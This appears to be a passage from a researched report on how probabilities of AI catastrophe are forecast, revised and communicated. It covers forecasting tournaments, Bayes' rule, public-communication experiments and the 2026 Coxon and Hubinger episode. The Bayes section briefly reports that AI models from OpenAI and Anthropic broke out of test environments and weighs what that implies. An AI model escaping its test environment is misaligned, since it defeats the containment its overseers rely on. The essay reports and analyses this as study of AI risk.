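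Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. In one of the paper's examples, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero. But if everyone knows that one of them always researches questions thoroughly, the others have to do the same to match that person's answer.

Another weakness is that a forecaster who has found an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to see it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent.

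They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for coming closest to the real outcomes, another for coming closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

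| What the prizes rewarded | Error of people's best guesses | Error of their whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters' predictions made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who tried to match the outcome, but their whole ranges were slightly less accurate. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were good at these questions, so the test can't show what happens when the group being matched is wrong.

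In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of the number of deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

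In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though on average the difference was small. The difference could be much larger for AI. If Finn believes the risk is 10 percent but expects the other group's median to be 1 percent, he will earn most by saying 1 percent. Karger and colleagues think people have little reason to expect bias from a group with a strong record, but that depends on how accurate the group remains on questions about AI.

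### How forecasters have done on AI

The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than AI experts did. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

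| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
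| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result alone favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. One general speed-up in AI could have produced all four, so they aren't independent, but they are still much stronger evidence than a decade without a catastrophe.

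Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there they were right to.

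Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

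Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI's progress in mathematics also surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven. Todd, who had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, calls that estimate "woefully off".

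These mistakes make superforecasters' record on other subjects a weaker reason to trust their low estimates of AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability of extinction from AI rose more than fourfold, to 1 percent, when they assumed that AI would become very powerful by 2070. Superforecasters who now accept that they underestimated how fast AI would progress could therefore raise their estimates most of the way to 1 percent without changing their minds about anything else.

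Superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't show that they are wrong about the rest of the argument. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though its abilities grew much faster than they expected. Someone can likewise underestimate how quickly AI will become powerful and still be right that people will keep control of it.

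The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks, including extinction. Worried experts therefore can't cite the short-range scores as support either. Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

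### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI forecasters reached parity in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting ability. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute had earlier extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that parity would come in November.

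Superforecasters don't always expect AI to progress more slowly than other people do. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast was that AI would beat the human benchmark in forecasting by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033.

The institute acknowledges an obvious flaw in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters were working largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows to everyone. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than they would have by repeating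 the market price. After a correction for the number of entries tested, none of them, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price.

A more direct contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a margin that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

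*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) considers how far this success extends to less ordinary forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI has probably improved since then but is still worse than the top superforecasters.

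Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one in which AI causes alarming accidents and one in which it doesn't. Governments are much more likely to sign a treaty limiting AI if the accidents happen.

| Future | Chance of a treaty | Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 20% | 40% |
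| Calm | 10% | 2% | 5% |

The treaty at least halves the risk in both futures. Yet the overall probability of catastrophe is 18 percent if governments sign it and 11 percent if they don't, because most treaties are signed in the alarming future. A minister who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that signing raises the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky advises giving estimates that depend on what people do, and anyone who follows that advice has to avoid the same mistake.

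Karger and colleagues avoided it in their Covid study by telling forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. Alexander suggests that AI systems could work through many combinations of circumstances and change only the policy in each. The institute is testing whether the systems can do this in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see how the result differs, which they can't do in the real world.

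Alexander thinks forecasters' usual techniques also seem to fail on AI progress. In the early summer of 2026, he writes, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Within months, OpenAI had published an AI system's solution to one. Some experts he spoke to doubt that forecasters have any special difficulty with AI.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander also warns that there is less evidence about how AI forecasters handle long-term or "truly weird" events. He asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1 and 2.2 percent. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the forecasters' expertise. He admitted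 that it was "a bad look" to reject their answer the first time one seriously challenged his views.

Forecasting AI catastrophe involves all these difficulties, so the models' record of forecasting elections and prices gives little support to the estimates in the Automated AI Risk Outlook.

### Revising a probability

People can revise a numerical estimate by a rule long before anyone can score it. Bayes' theorem tells them to multiply their odds by how much likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't:

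new odds = old odds × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe).

Finn's 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise his odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. For example, his estimate implies that 100 of 1,000 possible futures end in catastrophe. If the evidence appears in 60 percent of those 100 futures and 20 percent of the other 900, it appears in 240 futures, and 60 of them, or a quarter, end in catastrophe.

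If Finn looks for this evidence and doesn't find it, he should lower his estimate to about 5 percent, because catastrophe follows in 40 of the 760 futures without it. Someone who had said only that AI was "a serious risk" would have no number to update and could repeat the claim whatever the evidence.

People who apply the rule to the same evidence can still disagree, because they start from different probabilities. The evidence that takes Eva from 1 percent to about 3 would take someone who started at 50 percent to 75. They may also disagree about the factor of three. In 2026, for example, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. Finn might think this much likelier in a future where people lose control of AI. Eva might reply that early, limited escapes teach companies to prevent worse ones, so her factor could be below 1. If they stated their factors, they would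 at least find out that Finn thinks the escapes raise the probability of catastrophe and Eva thinks they lower it.

People also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If Finn reads two reports of the same escape and triples his odds each time, he will reach 50 percent when he should have stopped at 25.

An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on the method used. One blogger, who published an estimate in 2025 and revised it a year later, split the argument for AI doom into separate claims, gave each a probability, and arrived at 37.5 percent. The blogger then multiplied that figure by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm, which reduced it to about 3.4 percent.

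A year later, the separate claims gave 42.22 percent. The writer had become more pessimistic about some of them but more hopeful about stopping a dangerous AI in time, because limited incidents had come first and people were paying attention. The writer also dropped the adjustments for failed prophecies and calm officials, and now took a weighted average with the superforecasters' view. The median superforecaster in a 2026 survey had given a 0.88 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the new estimate was

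0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42 percent.

The writer acknowledged that nearly all of the increase came from the new way of combining the figures. With the old multipliers, the new claims would have given only 3.8 percent. The old method also wrongly multiplied probabilities, whereas Bayes' theorem multiplies odds. Without that error, the first estimate would have been about 5 percent. The new method has a weakness too, because its result depends heavily on how the figures are averaged. Averaging log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9 percent instead of 17.42 percent. Readers can check this only because the writer published each step. Anyone who saw just the two totals might have thought that a year of news had made doom five times as likely.

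People can revise their estimates after hearing arguments as well as after new events. In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave just before and just after the event. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

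The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 moved up and nobody moved down. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 moved down and none moved up.

This is roughly what one would expect if newcomers were learning arguments the experts already knew, or if a persuasive speaker had more influence on people who hadn't heard the replies. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience had chosen to come, the speaker had co-written the study, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

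The survey also asked, in the words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event 93 percent agreed, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. Because agreement was already so high, that question alone could hardly have shown that a third of the audience now thought the danger was greater.

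## How audiences respond to numbers

Opponents of numerical probabilities fear that a figure makes a guess look like a calculation, so people trust it too much and act on it too quickly. Supporters hope that a figure makes people more careful, because a 35 percent chance of killing civilians is harder to ignore than an "unlikely" one. Researchers have tested these ideas on military officers, news readers and people reading about volcanoes. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" reached a very large audience, though nobody can know how the same people would have reacted to a description in words.

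### Deciding whether to act

For their paper on national security professionals, Friedman and colleagues ran two experiments in August 2015. The participants were 407 officials, most of them American officers at or just below the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online.

In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike, or provision of military aid to local forces. Some saw the chances in words and others saw percentages. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

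In the middle version of the hostage story, analysts thought it "likely", or 65 percent likely, that the hostages were in a certain compound in Syria. If they were there, special forces were "very likely", or 80 percent likely, to bring them out alive. The raid was "unlikely", or 35 percent likely, to kill or wound civilians. If it failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages.

| Participants | What they read | Change in support for acting when they saw numbers |
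|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | All three stories | −0.10 |
| 199 officials at Air University | Middling hostage story only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three stories | −0.45 |

Numbers did not consistently raise support in any of the stories. They also made people more willing to wait for information. At Air University, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. People who worry that numbers carry false authority would have predicted more support and less willingness to wait.

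The evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless is stronger than the evidence that numbers make them more cautious. Support at the War College fell by 0.10 overall, which could easily be chance. The clearest drops among officials came from the middling hostage story, including a drop of 0.92 at the War College.

The researchers don't know whether people who saw numbers thought harder about the risks or just disliked acting on numerical guesses. Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, since these people felt no less confident about their decisions. The hostage story suggests another possibility, that numbers let people work out the combined odds. Anyone who sees 65 and 80 percent can multiply them and find that the raid has only a 52 percent chance of saving the hostages, but "likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied, and together they may sound much better than 52 percent.

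The numbers may also have conveyed worse odds than the words. According to an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite, people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. An officer who read that civilian casualties were "unlikely" may therefore have imagined less than half the risk that one who read "35 percent" did.

Everyone in the hostage experiment also read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. The results are therefore reassuring about numbers with such a warning, but less so about a bare "10 percent" in a headline.

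Greater caution could also lead to opposite policies on AI, because a minister might see either releasing a powerful model or imposing an expensive halt on AI development as the risky action. Friedman and colleagues say that their findings don't directly apply outside national security.

### Putting a number on one's own belief

In the other experiment, people made estimates themselves. They answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases, ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

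To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into seven bands that matched the phrases, then counted every percentage or phrase in a band as the same number. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. Other ways of converting the words reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 percent.

People who gave numbers did worse because they were too sure of themselves. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 for officials who used words. Friedman and colleagues suggest that someone who is fairly sure may start at 100 percent and come down only to 95. Using words, the same person might choose "very likely", which on the official American scale can mean as little as 80 percent.

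This seems to conflict with the study of rounding, in which exact numbers were more accurate than broad categories. But the participants in that study were tournament forecasters, who got feedback and often had training. In the newer comparison, the weakest participants also account for much of the gap, and the more accurate half of the officials showed no reliable difference between numbers and words.

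A journalist who asks a politician for a p(doom) is therefore likely to get a more extreme answer than the politician's knowledge justifies. Training can reduce overconfidence on ordinary questions. An hour of training did so in the forecasting tournaments, and in a later study of some 2,000 national security officials, Friedman found that two minutes helped. Nobody can check whether such training also improves estimates of the probability of human extinction.

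Friedman and colleagues conclude that their two experiments favour numbers on balance, though they accept that numbers have drawbacks. That conclusion seems right for agencies that can train their analysts, but it is less clear that it holds for a public debate in which anyone can name a figure.

### Admitting uncertainty

Experts who give a number may worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 participants in total. In one, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat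 uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower". All of them rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had little effect on trust, and its effect on trust in the figure could have been due to chance. The verbal warning reduced trust in the figure much more. When four of the experiments were combined, the range did slightly lower trust in the figure, but far less than the verbal warning did, and it had practically no effect on trust in the source.

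The pattern largely held on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the reported rate of 3.9 percent made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce readers' trust in it or in the statisticians.

Estimates of AI catastrophe need much wider ranges than these. One of the experiments came closer, with a fall in unemployment of 116,000 and a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. Trust fell when people saw the range alone, but not significantly when they also saw the central figure. So a speaker who says "10 percent, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 30" may keep more trust than one who says only "3 to 30 percent".

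These experiments used facts that statisticians had already measured, not forecasts. People may be less forgiving of a wide range when they learn that it isn't based on data.

Readers may also miss very brief warnings that a number is uncertain. When the researchers wrote "an estimated 116,000" instead of "116,000", people did not think the figure was any less certain. An AI researcher who writes "roughly 10 percent" may therefore need another sentence to explain that the figure is a personal judgment.

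### Blame after an unlikely event

An expert who calls a disaster unlikely risks looking foolish if it happens. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether using numbers protects an expert's reputation. They told 291 people that a volcano was erupting and that a volcanologist had estimated the chance of lava flowing 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the version, the estimate was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both together. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, both before and after learning that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres.

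The expert lost credibility in every version, but least with the number alone and most with the word alone. People also judged the numerical forecast to be less wrong, although "unlikely" was supposed to mean the same thing. When the estimate combined a word and a number, "20% likelihood (unlikely)" seemed to hurt credibility less than "unlikely (20% likelihood)", which hurt it significantly more than the number alone.

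In two further experiments, about floods and forest fires, people judged an expert who said "10–30%" or "15–25%" about as favorably as one who said "20%". Someone who thinks an exact figure would be dishonest can therefore give a range without losing this advantage.

Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, argue that "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that the event won't happen, so the forecast seems plainly wrong when it does.

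These results also bear on the fear that numbers give experts false authority. Before participants learned the outcome, whether the volcanologist used a percentage or a word had no consistent effect on how credible they found the volcanologist. But volcanologists already have authority and long records of eruptions, so the result might differ for an AI researcher, whose field has no similar record.

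People who had seen numbers and people who had seen words made similar choices about evacuating a city and buying insurance, so the ratings did not lead to different decisions either.

The volcano example could also apply to AI companies. If a company calls a serious accident "very unlikely" and it happens, people will probably feel misled. If the company says "2 percent", more of them may remember that it had allowed for the possibility. But numbers don't seem to help when an expert calls an event likely and it doesn't happen. If the predicted date passes without human extinction, someone who gave it a 95 percent chance should expect to lose about as much credibility as someone who called it "almost certain".

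### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's complaint was more specific than that phrase suggests, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

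Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the probability at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with its makers' intentions.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Many people thought Hubinger's reply was either a disastrous blunder or a marketing trick, since Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI.

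Axios attributes the uproar to a difference in how people use probabilities. Within an AI company, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public compares it with the risks of planes, medicines and nuclear reactors, where hardly anyone would accept 10 percent. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe.

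The two interpretations are more compatible than they sound. If Hubinger's credence really is over 10 percent, uncertainty about the figure doesn't make the danger smaller. As with Hinton's bus, a passenger would have good reason to leave the plane even if the safety chief was only guessing. The public would therefore be right to find the risk alarming, even if people mistakenly thought somebody had measured it.

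The public would be overreacting to Hubinger's figure only if he used "10 percent" to mean "I can't rule it out". Some people use small percentages that way, as Holden Karnofsky warned. But Hubinger also wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly" believed AI could kill everyone, which suggests he meant to raise an alarm.

### Did the number mislead people?

Shendruk thinks "10 percent" sounds scientific and gives authority to an otherwise wild claim. Gold agrees, and praises the engineer Bryan Cantrill for calling it irresponsible to spread fear in this way. Their claims about what readers think are plausible, but neither writer offers a survey of readers to support them.

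Some of the coverage clearly presented the figure as a personal opinion. Slashdot used "believes" in the headline of *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) and jokingly filed the story under "shared personal beliefs". A subheading in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure with an American football team's chances of reaching the playoffs. The joke gave readers a sense of scale, but it also compared one man's judgment with odds in a sport that has results every week.

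People did get details wrong. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade" but then repeats the same figure as the chance of destruction by 2030, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

Stanciuc, by contrast, thought Hubinger had honestly described the state of his own work instead of pretending the problem was under control. His number made his description clearer, because people who had heard for years that AI posed "a serious risk" could now tell that at least one senior researcher did not mean one in a million.

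Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave a less precise warning the same week, without a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". In 2023 he had given a 22 percent chance that AI would take over at some point. Readers can't tell from "meaningful" whether he now puts the risk over the next few years at 2 percent or 30 percent.

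It is hard to say how much of the alarm the number caused. Coxon's accusation of gambling with people's lives was frightening without a number. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent had been public for some time without setting off a comparable panic. Hubinger's post gave the figure alongside an admission that his company had no plan, which might have caused an uproar by itself.

Timing probably mattered too. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, a security incident involving OpenAI and an AI breakthrough in mathematics had drawn many more people's attention to AI, and the same kind of warning spread much further.

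Both readings seem partly right. People learned from the number roughly how large Hubinger thought the danger was, which softer words would have left unclear, but many may have had little idea where the number came from. He did write "I personally think", but that may be as easy to overlook as "estimated" was in the unemployment experiment. He might have explained more fully by writing, "This is my judgment, not a calculation, and other researchers give figures from below 1 percent to above 90." Valentine, who also wants researchers to explain themselves better, admits to having no great short-term solution.

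None of the experiments described here used a warning about AI catastrophe. To test the effect of the number, researchers could show randomly chosen people the same warning from the same scientist, with the risk described as "10 percent", "10 percent, which is only my own judgment" or "serious". They could then ask people what probability they thought the scientist had in mind, whether they believed someone had calculated it, and what they wanted governments to do. Since many officials in Wark's survey took "a serious possibility" to mean about 60 percent, the experiment would also need a version that said "60 percent". Otherwise, if "serious" frightened people more than "10 percent", researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the word or to the higher probability they took it to mean.
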